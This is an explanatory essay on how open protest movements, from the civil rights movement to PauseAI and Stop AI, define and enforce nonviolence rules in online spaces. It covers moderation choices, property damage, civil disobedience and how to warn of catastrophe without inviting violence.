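# How open protest movements build and enforce nonviolence norms in online spaces

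## Open movements, nonviolence and online spaces

Open protest movements let people join or speak without vetting, so a group may have to answer for an attack by a stranger who has posted on its public server. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, faced this in April 2026, when police arrested a man over an attack on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him on its server over about two years (*Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence*, 2026).

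Organisers cannot prevent every such attack, but they can decide what the group forbids and try to get people they have never met to follow those rules. Civil rights organisers in the United States did this in the 1950s and 1960s through church meetings and rehearsals. A group that meets mostly on a chat server has to find other ways.

### Who belongs to an open movement

People take part at three levels. A participant is someone who posts or turns up. A volunteer has taken on tasks and agreed to rules. An organiser speaks or decides for the group. PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol*, its rules for preventing harm at events and online, applies to all three.

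Anyone can join PauseAI's server on Discord, a chat service where groups run their own channels. Becoming a volunteer takes longer. According to PauseAI's *Organization*, the person signs up, and someone from an onboarding team invites them to a one-on-one call and asks them to take part in a local group, start one, or join a team with a particular job. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, has invited people to apply to run its local groups as volunteers for five to ten hours a week.

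The arrested man never got past the first level. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, as saying that he "didn't get any further in onboarding". Some online commentators still called him a "PauseAI activist". Outsiders rarely know about the levels, and the word "member" covers all of them, so a group that wants people to accept the distinction needs to explain it publicly before anything goes wrong.

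A nonviolence norm is a rule against violence that members expect one another to follow and that the group enforces. PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* has each protester pledge to avoid physical and verbal aggression and not to provoke it in others. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* also covers online spaces. It forbids threats, including sharing someone's private information, and lists responses ranging from an informal reminder to a permanent ban and a report to the authorities. Newcomers can learn from these documents what the group wants, but the written rules become norms only when participants object to one another's breaches and organisers are willing to sanction people they like.

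A group can forbid violence and still organise direct action and civil disobedience, so its nonviolent protests may be illegal. Direct action means acting on a target oneself, for example by blockade or occupation, instead of asking an authority to act. Civil disobedience means breaking a law openly and without violence, and accepting arrest.

### Principled and strategic nonviolence

Principled nonviolence rests on the belief that violence is wrong, while strategic nonviolence rests on the belief that it fails. The US civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr. held both beliefs. His *Nonviolence and Racial Justice* (1957) first objects that violence solves no social problem and creates new, more complicated ones. It then argues that a resister must also avoid "internal violence of spirit", because love, in the sense of a redeeming good will toward everyone, forbids hating an opponent. As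 a student, King had believed that loving one's enemies could work only between individuals. Reading Gandhi weakened his doubts, and leading the Montgomery bus boycott turned an idea he accepted intellectually into "a commitment to a way of life" (*Pilgrimage to nonviolence*, The Christian Century, April 1960).

The strategic case for nonviolence owes most to Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who catalogued methods of nonviolent struggle. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) observed that most people who had used these methods were not committed to them on principle. They had used violence before, or would have in other circumstances, and chose nonviolence because it improved their chances. Sharp argued that nonviolence can win because rulers depend on the people they rule. A government loses power if enough officials, workers and soldiers refuse to cooperate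 for long enough. Violence against peaceful resisters can speed this up by repelling bystanders, foreign governments and sometimes the ruler's own troops, an effect Sharp called "political jiu-jitsu". Resisters who hit back lose this advantage, so he warned that compromising nonviolent discipline carries a severe risk of contributing to defeat.

King's and Sharp's reasons for nonviolence lead to rather different norms. On King's reasoning, a hateful post about an opponent would be a breach in itself, whereas on Sharp's it matters because it loses the movement support. The strategic reason also no longer applies to anyone who stops believing that peaceful methods will work in time. King watched this happen in the 1960s, when Black Power advocates such as Stokely Carmichael began to reject nonviolence. In a 1967 passage included in the King Institute's *Nonviolence*, he wrote that people seldom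 questioned nonviolence while their hopes were coming true, and that despair set in when those hopes collapsed. Someone who expects human extinction within a few years has even less reason to be patient.

A principled commitment to nonviolence probably holds up better under despair than a pragmatic one, but an open group can hardly demand it of everyone who joins. *Principled and Pragmatic Peace* (Spencer, 2012) summarises Sharp's advice that people who hold nonviolence as a principle should work with those who do not, without trying to convert them, since the attempt may only alienate them. A group can ask for peaceful conduct without examining anyone's convictions. PauseAI gives both principled and pragmatic reasons, calling violence "antithetical to everything we stand for" in its statement on the attack and "the quickest way to undermine our message" in its pledge for protesters.

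### The movements

Nonviolent action can serve good or bad causes. Sharp made this point, and the Albert Einstein Institution's *On Nonviolent Action* repeats it. Movements with opposed aims have therefore used the same methods, and their experiences can be compared whatever one thinks of their goals.

The US civil rights movement fought racial segregation and the exclusion of Black Americans from voting, chiefly from the mid-1950s to the late 1960s. The bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, began in December 1955 and brought Martin Luther King Jr. to prominence. He went on to lead the Southern Christian Leadership Conference. The King Institute's *The Papers of Martin Luther King, Jr., Volume V* recounts that students began a wave of sit-ins at segregated lunch counters early in 1960 and in April formed the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which King joined as an adviser. Activists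 also marched, registered voters and rode buses across state lines to test desegregation rulings.

The US anti-abortion movement became a national force after the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* ruling established a constitutional right to abortion in 1973, and has continued since the Court overturned that ruling in 2022. The National Right to Life Committee lobbies and backs candidates, and the March for Life brings crowds to Washington each January. Operation Rescue, which Randall Terry founded in the mid-1980s, used civil disobedience. Its supporters sat down in front of clinic doors, and police arrested thousands of them. From 1993 a handful of extremists murdered doctors and clinic staff. In 1994 Congress made it a federal crime to block a clinic entrance.

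The modern animal rights movement dates from the 1970s; the philosopher Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals has relied on publicity stunts and undercover investigations since 1980. Direct Action Everywhere, founded in California in 2013, openly removes animals from farms and accepts prosecution. The Animal Liberation Front, which emerged in Britain in 1976, is the extreme case of an open movement because it has no membership and anyone who frees animals or damages property within its published guidelines can claim its name.

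Extinction Rebellion began in Britain in 2018 to force faster cuts in carbon emissions. Its supporters blocked London bridges that November and occupied several sites in the city in April 2019, when police made more than a thousand arrests. Nonviolence is one of its ten principles, and any local group that accepts them may act in its name. At the start of 2023, its British organisers announced that they would move away from public disruption and towards large, peaceful crowds, while the newer Just Stop Oil continued its disruptive protests.

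Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. The group took its name from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published that March. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It uses only lawful methods, such as demonstrations and petitions. PauseAI US, under Elmore, registered in California in January 2024 and reports more than 50 local groups in 25 states and 194 meetings with lawmakers.

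Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Both had been involved in PauseAI, and Elmore told Goldman that she had "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law in protest. Stop AI says neither has been a member since 2025. It describes itself as a "non-violent civil resistance organization" and wants a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans. In February 2025 police arrested Reichstadter and two others who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. He had earlier climbed a Washington bridge to protest the 2022 abortion ruling. The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a group like this brings to law-abiding groups with similar aims.

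UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likened Stop AI's approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and quoted the group's website as saying that nonviolent movements "can meet their goals quickly" when enough people cooperate. Sharp wrote more cautiously that nonviolent struggle had sometimes succeeded within weeks or days, but that refusal had to be widespread. A sit-in by a few people does not meet that condition. Stop AI claimed in an October 2024 press release that a small group could "very easily" stop the technology by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), an organiser made a weaker claim, that a small group could be a thorn in OpenAI's side but that stopping development would take many communities acting together.

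People also carry methods from one movement to another. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain with Harry Atkinson at the end of 2025 to press for citizens' assemblies on AI. The group calls itself a "non-violent grassroots movement" in *Let People Control AI*. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two groups led hundreds of people through central London on 5 December 2026.

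### What changes online

Joining a sit-in in 1960 meant finding the people who were planning it, whereas anyone can join a public chat server in seconds, from any country, and may go unnoticed. Organisers learn little from members' usernames. The man arrested in April had posted in PauseAI's server as "Butlerian Jihadist", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*. Aliases protect honest participants from employers and harassers, which is a good reason to allow them, but they also prevent organisers from matching a worrying post to a face at a meeting or telling whether someone they have banned has come back.

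Most people in such spaces read but never post. A rough rule of thumb for online communities is that nine in ten members are silent, though the share varies a great deal. Silence affects norms because members judge what others will tolerate by how they react. A speaker who called for violence in a church hall would have heard objections and seen people leave, but the same words in a quiet channel may draw no response, which a newcomer can easily mistake for agreement.

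High message volume also makes individuals harder to notice. PauseAI has said its server gets about 100 messages a day. If that rate had held for two years, the arrested man's 34 messages would have been roughly one in every two thousand. A moderator could have read all of his messages without forming any impression of him.

Posts last, however, and anyone can search them. After the attack, reporters went back through messages several months old, and remarks that people would have forgotten after a meeting became evidence about the whole group. The record also helped PauseAI, which could count his messages, check them for calls to violence and publish the result.

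The host company also has its own rules. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reported that Discord banned the man for "off-platform behavior", and the company can remove a user or close a server whatever the group thinks. No single group of moderators sees everything, because most of PauseAI's local groups use its main server but some run their own or talk on WhatsApp. Elmore pointed out that the man had posted on the global server and not in the channels of PauseAI US, a real distinction that few readers of a news story would know about.

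Several older methods relied on meeting face to face. Before the Nashville sit-ins of 1960, students practised taking insults and blows from friends playing white hecklers. Ministers could vouch for people they knew, and marshals walked beside marches to calm anyone who lost their temper. Leaders taught by example in front of people who knew them. King, with guidance from the pacifists Bayard Rustin and Glenn Smiley, decided against armed bodyguards despite threats to his life, and responded to the bombing of his home with compassion.

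A written pledge works as well online as on paper, and groups can do some rehearsal over video. Vouching mostly does not work online, because a newcomer may not have met anyone on the server. PauseAI's one-on-one call restores some of that contact, and its guide for local groups describes local organising as "the heart and soul" of the movement. But the calls and local groups reach only people who come forward, and PauseAI says the arrested man had never attended an event.

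### Why groups stay open

A group could keep out most strangers by closing its server. The strongest reason not to is that it needs many supporters. PauseAI argues that politicians have no voters pressing them on the risk of human extinction, and reports that a member of the European Parliament agreed with the group but could not act without public support. It has run on about $600,000 since 2023, so it also needs volunteers, who start as strangers. Its crowds have grown. A London protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* put a joint march with Pull the Plug in early 2026 at about 300 at its peak, and Mills put PauseAI's rally on 21 November at around 1,000. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, mentioned only hundreds. Growing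 public alarm about AI surely accounts for some of this growth, but a closed group would have had trouble taking in the newcomers.

Openness also lends a movement legitimacy. A movement that demands democratic control of a technology would look odd if it met in secret, and PauseAI's *Values* includes "transparency by default", with meetings and a Discord server that anyone can join. At the march in early 2026, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that they did not agree on everything and that this was a reason to listen to them. But each ally in a broad coalition brings people who have never accepted the others' rules.

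PauseAI also argues that without organised, peaceful movements, frightened people would be isolated and desperate, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising mattered all the more after the attack, "to give people something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, similarly thinks that ignoring people's fears feeds resentment, as it did with the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to violence against machinery in the early nineteenth century. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and a critic of these groups, thinks instead that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence.

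The April case is consistent with either view. The accused man had access to a peaceful outlet for two years and did not use it. Perhaps nobody got him to do anything beyond posting, or perhaps what he read there or elsewhere made him more afraid. Nobody can count the attacks that a march or a petition drive prevented, so the argument that peaceful outlets prevent violence rests more on plausibility than on evidence. It is more plausible for people who do things alongside others than for someone who can post under an alias for two years and never meet anyone.

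## Deciding what counts as violence

Nearly every group in this comparison calls itself nonviolent. Operation Rescue's supporters used the word while blocking clinic doors with their bodies, and Extinction Rebellion's supporters used it while stopping trains. The Animal Liberation Front's guidelines apply it to a campaign that has included arson. A newcomer who reads "we are nonviolent" at the top of a chat server therefore learns little about what the group will tolerate. Organisers have to decide how far the ban on hurting people goes, whether it covers property, whether members may break the law peacefully, what counts as a threat, and whether anyone may discuss violence in general.

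### Reasons for having a rule

In an undated position paper, Extinction Rebellion calls nonviolence "non-negotiable" for anyone acting under its name. Its reasons come mainly from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared uprisings between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Violent uprisings drew mostly young, able-bodied men, and more of them led to civil war after winning. Extinction Rebellion adds that police and soldiers know how to deal with an armed opponent and will always outmatch one.

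These findings apply only partly to protest groups. Chenoweth and Stephan studied campaigns to topple a government or win independence, while a climate or AI group usually wants a change of policy. They also classified campaigns by their main methods, so a "nonviolent" campaign could include some rioting, and the totals don't show whether one broken window harms a campaign. Readers of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argued over the claim, which they attributed to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that terrorism achieves less than nonviolence. One doubted the research because they thought nobody wants to write or approve a paper concluding that violent protest works. Another replied that Hamas's violence has not obviously brought Palestinian independence closer.

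The case against violence over AI depends less on those statistics. According to *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, harming a laboratory's employees would turn them into martyrs and lead their colleagues to treat anyone who raised a safety concern as a security threat. Damage to a data centre could disrupt hospitals and emergency services that share it. Once the public linked the movement with violence, opponents could also stage an attack and blame it on activists. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* calls the attacks on Altman and his home "morally wrong" and treats this as a more important objection than the practical ones.

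### Harm to people and damage to property

No group here permits its members to attack people, but the wording of the rules leaves gaps. Extinction Rebellion's rebel code, which everyone at its protests is supposed to follow, rules out violence "physical or verbal". Yet the group refuses in its position paper to condemn people elsewhere who use force to defend their families and communities, arguing that safety is often a privilege. A member could reasonably wonder whether they may hit back if someone drags them off a road. Civil rights trainers told demonstrators not to, and Sharp's warning about discipline supports that instruction. Most people would still think it harsh to expel someone for a reflex. A group can forbid retaliation and still be lenient with someone who hits back in a moment of panic.

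Movements disagree more sharply about whether damaging property is violence. The Animal Liberation Front's guidelines tell activists to free animals, to inflict economic damage on those who profit from exploiting them, and to take all necessary precautions against harming any animal, human or non-human. On this view, property cannot suffer, and destroying it may directly prevent animals from suffering. Extinction Rebellion's paper comes close to this reasoning when it declines to condemn activists who disable a fracking rig. But attackers have to be certain that nobody will get hurt. In 1987, people acting in the Front's name burned a half-built veterinary laboratory in Davis, California, causing several million dollars of damage. The fire injured nobody, but arsonists cannot guarantee that in advance.

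Damage to property can also lead to violence against people. Owners and guards may use force to protect a building, and intruders may resist. Melley (2026), in *London judge sentences Palestine Action activists for raid at Israeli defense factory*, reported on four people who smashed equipment at a British site of the arms company Elbit Systems. The raid caused £1.2 million of damage and ended in a clash that left a police officer with a broken back. The judge found a "terrorist connection" in their aim of stopping the company's work or forcing the government to stop it. Groups that define violence as harm to people are still affected by how courts and the public see such a raid.

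Extinction Rebellion tries to settle borderline cases by public perception. Its paper contrasts masked people who throw bricks and run with members of an earlier campaign against Heathrow Airport's expansion, who walked calmly up to a window, cracked it with a small punch and waited to take responsibility. The group rules out only "significant" property damage, because it could put other participants at risk by association. In April 2021 its supporters broke windows at the London headquarters of Barclays and HSBC. One jury convicted the seven women who had gone to Barclays, and another acquitted the nine who had gone to HSBC. Since juries can disagree about such similar acts, an organiser cannot be sure how "the general public" will see one.

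Protesters can be convicted even for using washable paint. In 2023 two young men sprayed water-based orange paint on the Radcliffe Camera, a historic Oxford library. Just Stop Oil (2026) reported that the judge refused to let them argue proportionality or a belief that the owner would have consented, and gave them suspended sentences. A flat ban on property damage spares organisers these arguments. Stop the Money Pipeline, a coalition against the financing of fossil fuels, has participants promise that "We will not destroy property." PauseAI and Stop AI both count property damage as violence, so Stop AI, despite its radical reputation, has a stricter rule on property than Extinction Rebellion.

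### Breaking the law without violence

A sit-in may be a crime even if it hurts nobody and breaks nothing. The anti-abortion movement split over whether to break the law in this way. People in Operation Rescue believed that children were dying inside the clinics, and thought that anyone who shared this belief but stayed on the pavement was not acting on it. At lawful vigils, such as those of 40 Days for Life, which began in Texas in 2004, people pray on public ground and keep off clinic property. Organisers can repeat a vigil for years without losing volunteers to jail, and more people are willing to join a vigil than a sit-in.

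Blockades also confront people who have done nothing to the protesters. A patient who cannot get through a clinic door may feel threatened even if the people blocking it sit peacefully. The 1994 federal law on clinic entrances bans physical obstruction along with force and threats, but if a first offence involves only nonviolent obstruction, the maximum prison term is six months, half the usual maximum for a first offence.

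Direct Action Everywhere breaks the law openly. In an "open rescue", its activists enter a farm, film the conditions, take out sick animals and publish the footage with their faces showing. Animal Liberation Front raiders also take animals, but they hide their identities. Direct Action Everywhere's activists then argue in court that they were right. A Utah jury acquitted two of them in 2022 over a pair of piglets, and the following year a California jury convicted the group's co-founder Wayne Hsiung of conspiracy and trespass over entries to poultry farms. Activists who expect to explain themselves to a jury have a strong reason to avoid anything they could not defend.

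Openness is hard to reproduce in a chat channel. Extinction Rebellion's idea of accountability depends on the person who breaks a window staying beside it, but someone who anonymously urges others to break one doesn't risk being held responsible. A group that permits civil disobedience therefore has good reason to make people plan it under their real names, away from its public server.

### Threats and talk about violence

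Every group here bans threats, but they disagree about what counts as one. PauseAI US has the broadest definition. In a November 2025 statement that circulated with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, it said that it checks the signs at its protests and rejects some for words or images that could suggest violence, such as blood. It also forbids figurative language that someone might take as a threat. The statement says the group's purpose is to deliver "a moral message, never a threat". The group loses some striking slogans this way, and protesters may resent having their signs rejected, but an employee walking past cannot tell which protesters mean their metaphors literally.

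Extinction Rebellion's rules also cover ordinary manners. One of its ten principles is to avoid blaming and shaming, and in its paper the group asks members to stay respectful towards police and people in power. This is tactical, since officials find it easier to change sides if nobody has humiliated them. Transformer reported that in February 2025 a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at a conference and called a speaker a murderer. This was not a threat, but it counts as verbal aggression under PauseAI's protest pledge and as blaming under Extinction Rebellion's principles.

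General talk about violence is harder to write a rule for. Animal Think Tank, a British group that supports the animal justice movement, bans "endorsing physical violence of any form". Its guidance on a hypothetical riot at London's Smithfield meat market also discourages members from belittling the rioters. Read literally, the ban would cover Extinction Rebellion's solidarity with communities that defend themselves by force. It might also cover someone who wants governments to enforce an AI treaty militarily, as Yudkowsky has proposed. Most people see a difference between a state enforcing a treaty and a stranger attacking an office, so a group that bans endorsing violence needs to specify which kind it means.

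PauseAI's code of conduct has no separate clause on discussing violence in the abstract. According to Stop AI, whose account Goldman reported, the man police later arrested over the attack on Altman's home joined the group's public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting there several months before the alleged attack.

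A ban on discussing violence, like Stop AI's, keeps a channel from filling with arguments that moderators cannot tell apart from plans and that journalists could later quote. But someone who wants to ask whether violence works leaves without an answer. Nobody knows whether a conversation would have changed anything in the Stop AI case. A middle course is to ban endorsing, encouraging or planning violence, but let people ask whether it works as long as an organiser answers.

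### PauseAI and Stop AI

Before Stop AI existed, Sam Kirchner organised protests under the name "No AGI" (no artificial general intelligence). PauseAI US worked with him on one in front of OpenAI's San Francisco office on 12 February 2024, doing most of the organising and applying its usual rules. The break with Elmore came when Kirchner and Reichstadter wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors and obstruct the way out, and PauseAI's leaders refused.

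PauseAI's best argument for drawing the line at legality is that thousands of strangers don't have to invent a standard themselves. A volunteer in any country can find out whether a march is legal, but judging whether a blockade is justified takes experience and calm. The group talks to police and building security beforehand, and PauseAI US assigns a volunteer to keep the pavement clear. People inside an office can see that they are free to leave, which matters a lot in a building that has already received threats. Lawful conduct also helps a group that wants meetings with legislators.

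A rule that protest must be legal would have ruled out the lunch-counter sit-ins of 1960. A government can also narrow what is legal, as Britain did in 2023 when it criminalised "locking on", which means attaching oneself to objects or other people to cause disruption. PauseAI's protesters pledge to follow police instructions unless these conflict with their rights or safety, but the rule makes no exception for a member who thinks a law forbids something they are morally bound to do.

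The most persuasive argument for Stop AI's civil disobedience is that if a catastrophe is a few years off, as the group believes, parliaments may act too late. An arrest shows that a protester is serious, and a trial gives them a public hearing. In November 2025 a member of the group's defence team served a subpoena on Altman while he was on stage, which made the national news. Civil rights activists accepted jail for the same reasons. Critics reply that those activists broke segregation laws that were themselves unjust, whereas nobody at Stop AI objects to trespass law. King had a partial answer in his letter from Birmingham jail, where he argued that a reasonable rule about parade permits becomes unjust when officials use it to preserve segregation. Stop AI would have to show that property law protects something comparably wrong.

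Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, helped organise a blockade of OpenAI's entrance and refused to get up when police cleared it. A San Francisco jury was not persuaded that the danger of AI justified the offence, according to an Israeli report, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), and she received 14 days in jail in August 2026. In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, Holdo (2026) called her the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI. The district attorney welcomed the verdict as a rejection of the idea that protesters may endanger public safety for a cause. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk, thought it farcical to jail her while executives who warn that their own products could cause extinction go free.

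Blockades continued after the verdict. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters. Police arrested at least four for blocking the front doors, as Pho reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026). Stop AI no longer counts Reichstadter, one of those arrested, as a member, but its demonstrators were there with their signs, and the crowd chanted "Stop AI!" as police dragged one of the four away. A passer-by could hardly have told which protesters were acting for Stop AI.

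Four days later a man going by the name Elliot Callender began posting daily updates on a hunger strike outside the same building. In *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, Davis (2026) listed his demands that Anthropic stop work on AI that improves itself, stop training and developing AI altogether, and spend at least 80% of its "cash and revenue" lobbying for a treaty. Pho (2026) reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that Callender, who is 22, reached his tenth day on 2 December. Reichstadter had gone 30 days without food outside Anthropic in 2025, taking vitamins and electrolytes, and UnHerd found that the strike won press coverage but no response from the company.

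A hunger striker breaks no law by refusing food and threatens nobody else, yet may die, so legality alone does not settle whether a group should support a hunger strike. Sharp included fasting among the methods of nonviolent action. But in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, an online discussion of the 2025 strike, one participant described hunger strikes as partly coercive, ruled out any chance of coercing the company, and thought the strike would impress only people who already agreed. A group can leave an adult free to go on hunger strike and still refuse to organise one or to let members urge anyone to continue. People can encourage a striker online with little effort, but the striker may then feel unable to stop.

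### Who applies the rule

PauseAI's leaders could refuse Kirchner and Reichstadter because the organisation controls who acts for it. Extinction Rebellion has no such control over the local groups that accept its principles. These groups can be very small. A member told Dazed, a British magazine, that people trained in nonviolent action and then formed an "affinity group" of 10 to 15, which chose its own actions.

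On a Tuesday in October 2019, one such group announced that it would disrupt London's trains. Extinction Rebellion's own account, *Today's tube action* (2019), reports that members objected overwhelmingly to the nature, place and timing of the plan. A team that supports imprisoned activists passed the objections to the planners and issued an internal statement on Wednesday. Some planners withdrew, but the others climbed onto trains at Stratford, Canning Town and Shadwell on Thursday morning. At Canning Town, people on the platform pulled two of them off the roof.

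In its *Statement on today's Tube action*, Extinction Rebellion said that one activist had reacted "in self defence in a moment of panic" and accepted his accountability. It also maintained that the group had acted within its principles. That was defensible, since the plan involved no violence, and a jury later acquitted the three people who had stopped a train at Shadwell. But anyone could have predicted that commuters trying to get to work might lose their tempers. By the standard of public perception in Extinction Rebellion's own paper, the objectors interpreted the rule better, though they had no way to enforce it.

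After two earlier rows, Extinction Rebellion had already required other teams to scrutinise proposals for national actions, but the train group was operating locally, so the check did not apply to it. Local activists discussed the wider lessons online in *What have you learned from the Canning Town action?* (2019). One thought the planners had worked out the practicalities but ignored who lived in the area, putting white, middle-class people on top of trains in working-class districts. Another suggested that training had failed, though someone replied that many people who had completed an induction would still have opposed the action.

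Novara Media's *Is Extinction Rebellion’s Structure Fit for Purpose?* recounts that Extinction Rebellion dropped a planned action at Heathrow during a dispute that same summer, and that its co-founder Roger Hallam and a few others attempted it anyway in September as "Heathrow Pause". Extinction Rebellion could not stop them, but they no longer claimed to be acting for it.

The Animal Liberation Front enforces nonviolence almost entirely by controlling the use of its name. Its guidelines rule out harming people, so anyone who does cannot claim to belong. Activists in Britain who sent letter bombs in the 1980s and 1990s used other names, such as the Animal Rights Militia. The rule lets the Front disown violence afterwards, but the Front has nobody who could prevent it.

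A group on a chat server can do better than this with fairly little effort. It can name the people who approve actions, require a few days' notice, and tell anyone whose action is rejected not to use the group's name or channels. These rules have to cover local actions, because a small local group can damage the whole movement's reputation. Someone also needs the authority to act quickly, since the Canning Town train action took place only about two days after its planners announced it.

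### Six cases under two rules

Suppose one group adopts a strict rule that bans violence against people or property, all law-breaking, anything someone could take as a threat, and any suggestion that violence might be justified. A second group adopts a permissive rule that lets members break the law openly, cause minor damage if they stay and take responsibility, and argue about violence in the abstract. It still bans hurting or threatening people and any serious or secret damage. Moderators in each group consider the same six invented cases.

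| Post or proposal | Strict rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's sit in front of their doors on Monday until the police carry us away." | Remove: the plan is illegal. | Allow, if the fire exits stay clear. |
| "I'm going to put washable paint on their sign and wait for the police." | Remove: it damages property. | Allow: the damage is slight and the person will answer for it. |
| "The suffragettes burned empty houses and women got the vote. Why are we so sure violence fails?" | Remove, and explain why in private. | Allow, and have an organiser reply. |
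| A placard design that shows a chief executive with blood on his hands | Reject: it could look like a threat. | Allow: it accuses him of something. |
| A joke about a named executive getting hurt | Remove and warn. | Remove and warn. |
| A plan to wreck machines in an empty data centre at night | Remove and ban. | Remove and ban. |

The rules lead to different decisions on the first four cases. The groups disagree about the sit-in because they differ on whether peaceful law-breaking helps, and both positions are defensible. Allowing the paint is riskier for the permissive group than it looks, because the Oxford judge treated water-based paint as criminal damage and an organiser who encourages the plan might also be charged. By rejecting the placard, the strict group gives up a fair accusation to avoid frightening people.

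The two groups agree about the joke and the data centre. An activist who followed the Animal Liberation Front's guidelines might defend the night raid because the building is empty, but outsiders cannot know which hospitals depend on its machines.

Moderators will probably see the suffragette question far more often than the other five, and they will find it the hardest to judge. A history student, a provocateur and someone close to giving up on peaceful protest could all ask it in the same words. Under the strict rule, a moderator who removes the question also has to message the person privately, or the person learns only that the group will not discuss it. The permissive rule is more work for organisers, because someone has to notice the question soon and answer it well.

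## Warning of catastrophe without encouraging violence

An organiser who bans violence still has to describe the danger, and the description can undermine the ban. Anti-abortion campaigners say doctors kill children, and groups that want to stop AI say everyone may die. Someone who believes such a claim may wonder why the group would settle for a petition. A group cannot solve this by understating the danger it sees, because warning people is usually the reason it exists.

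### From the warning to violence

The reasoning that leads to violence starts from the claim that certain people are killing others, or soon will. Most people already believe that force is justified against a killer if nothing less will stop them. To justify a particular attack, a listener must also believe that it would prevent the deaths, that peaceful methods would not do so in time, and that the attack would not make matters worse. A warning about mass death makes only the first claim. Speakers often also suggest that peaceful methods are too slow when they tell a crowd that politicians have failed and time has almost run out.

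Opponents argue that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would be bombing data centres, so the people posting about it cannot mean it. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke noticed this response to an Anthropic researcher's resignation post, which said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone within the decade. One contributor to *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it* called the argument weak because it depends on several other premises. The argument also puts the idea of violence in front of people who may be looking for a reason to act.

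One reply, which Yudkowsky makes at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, is that violence would not prevent the harm. If one company stopped, others would buy the chips it no longer needed, and if one executive disappeared, the board would appoint another. A ban has to work in every country to work at all. However desperate a parent is, Yudkowsky writes, "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer". A reader objected that this comparison misses how an attacker probably thinks, since Altman does have some influence over the race and removing him might seem to delay it. Another suggested that an attacker might hope to frighten other people out of the industry. Yudkowsky answers the first point by arguing that a brief delay would only postpone everyone's death slightly, but he says less about intimidation.

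Other movements cannot use this reply so easily. Yudkowsky points out that campaigners who stop one coal plant, or get one state to outlaw abortion, have achieved part of what they wanted. By the same logic, someone who burns down a clinic may prevent some abortions, and someone who breaks into a hen shed may save the hens inside. Even for AI, the reply stops persuading people once they think they have found an attack that would work.

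Another reply is that violence undermines the means of preventing the harm. *You can't trust violence*, by an advocate of reducing AI risk, predicts that terrorism would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and lead them to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international agreement harder. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that reporters would cover threats and victims instead of the technical arguments, and that a crisis would favour leaders comfortable with secrecy and confrontation. This reply applies to any movement that needs a change in the law.

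Finally, violence is wrong even if it would work, which is the objection that PauseAI puts first. One argument is that an attacker who acts on a disputed forecast judges people without giving them a hearing. Yudkowsky stresses that people can foresee lawful force and avoid it, whereas nobody can plan around an unknown number of strangers with their own theories about who deserves to die. A reader answered that states also use force arbitrarily, and that people with no other recourse can be expected to defend themselves. That may be true under a dictatorship, but the argument does not apply to someone who can vote, sue and meet their representative.

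After an extremist murdered David Gunn, a doctor who performed abortions, in 1993, the former Florida minister Paul Hill circulated a statement arguing that people may use the same force to defend an unborn child as a born one. The following year he shot and killed another doctor, John Britton, and Britton's volunteer escort, James Barrett. The large anti-abortion organisations condemned such killings but continued to describe abortion as the killing of a child. Their position was consistent because they shared Hill's premise but rejected his conclusion that private citizens may use deadly force to prevent abortions.

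### How the movements describe the harm

When anti-abortion campaigners call abortion "murder", they describe something happening now and imply that there is a murderer. Campaigners who focus on one doctor, as Operation Rescue did with George Tiller, whom an extremist murdered in 2009, direct that accusation at someone whose name, workplace and home a listener can find. Other parts of the movement mainly talk to pregnant women and offer them help, which keeps the claim that abortion kills a child without singling anyone out.

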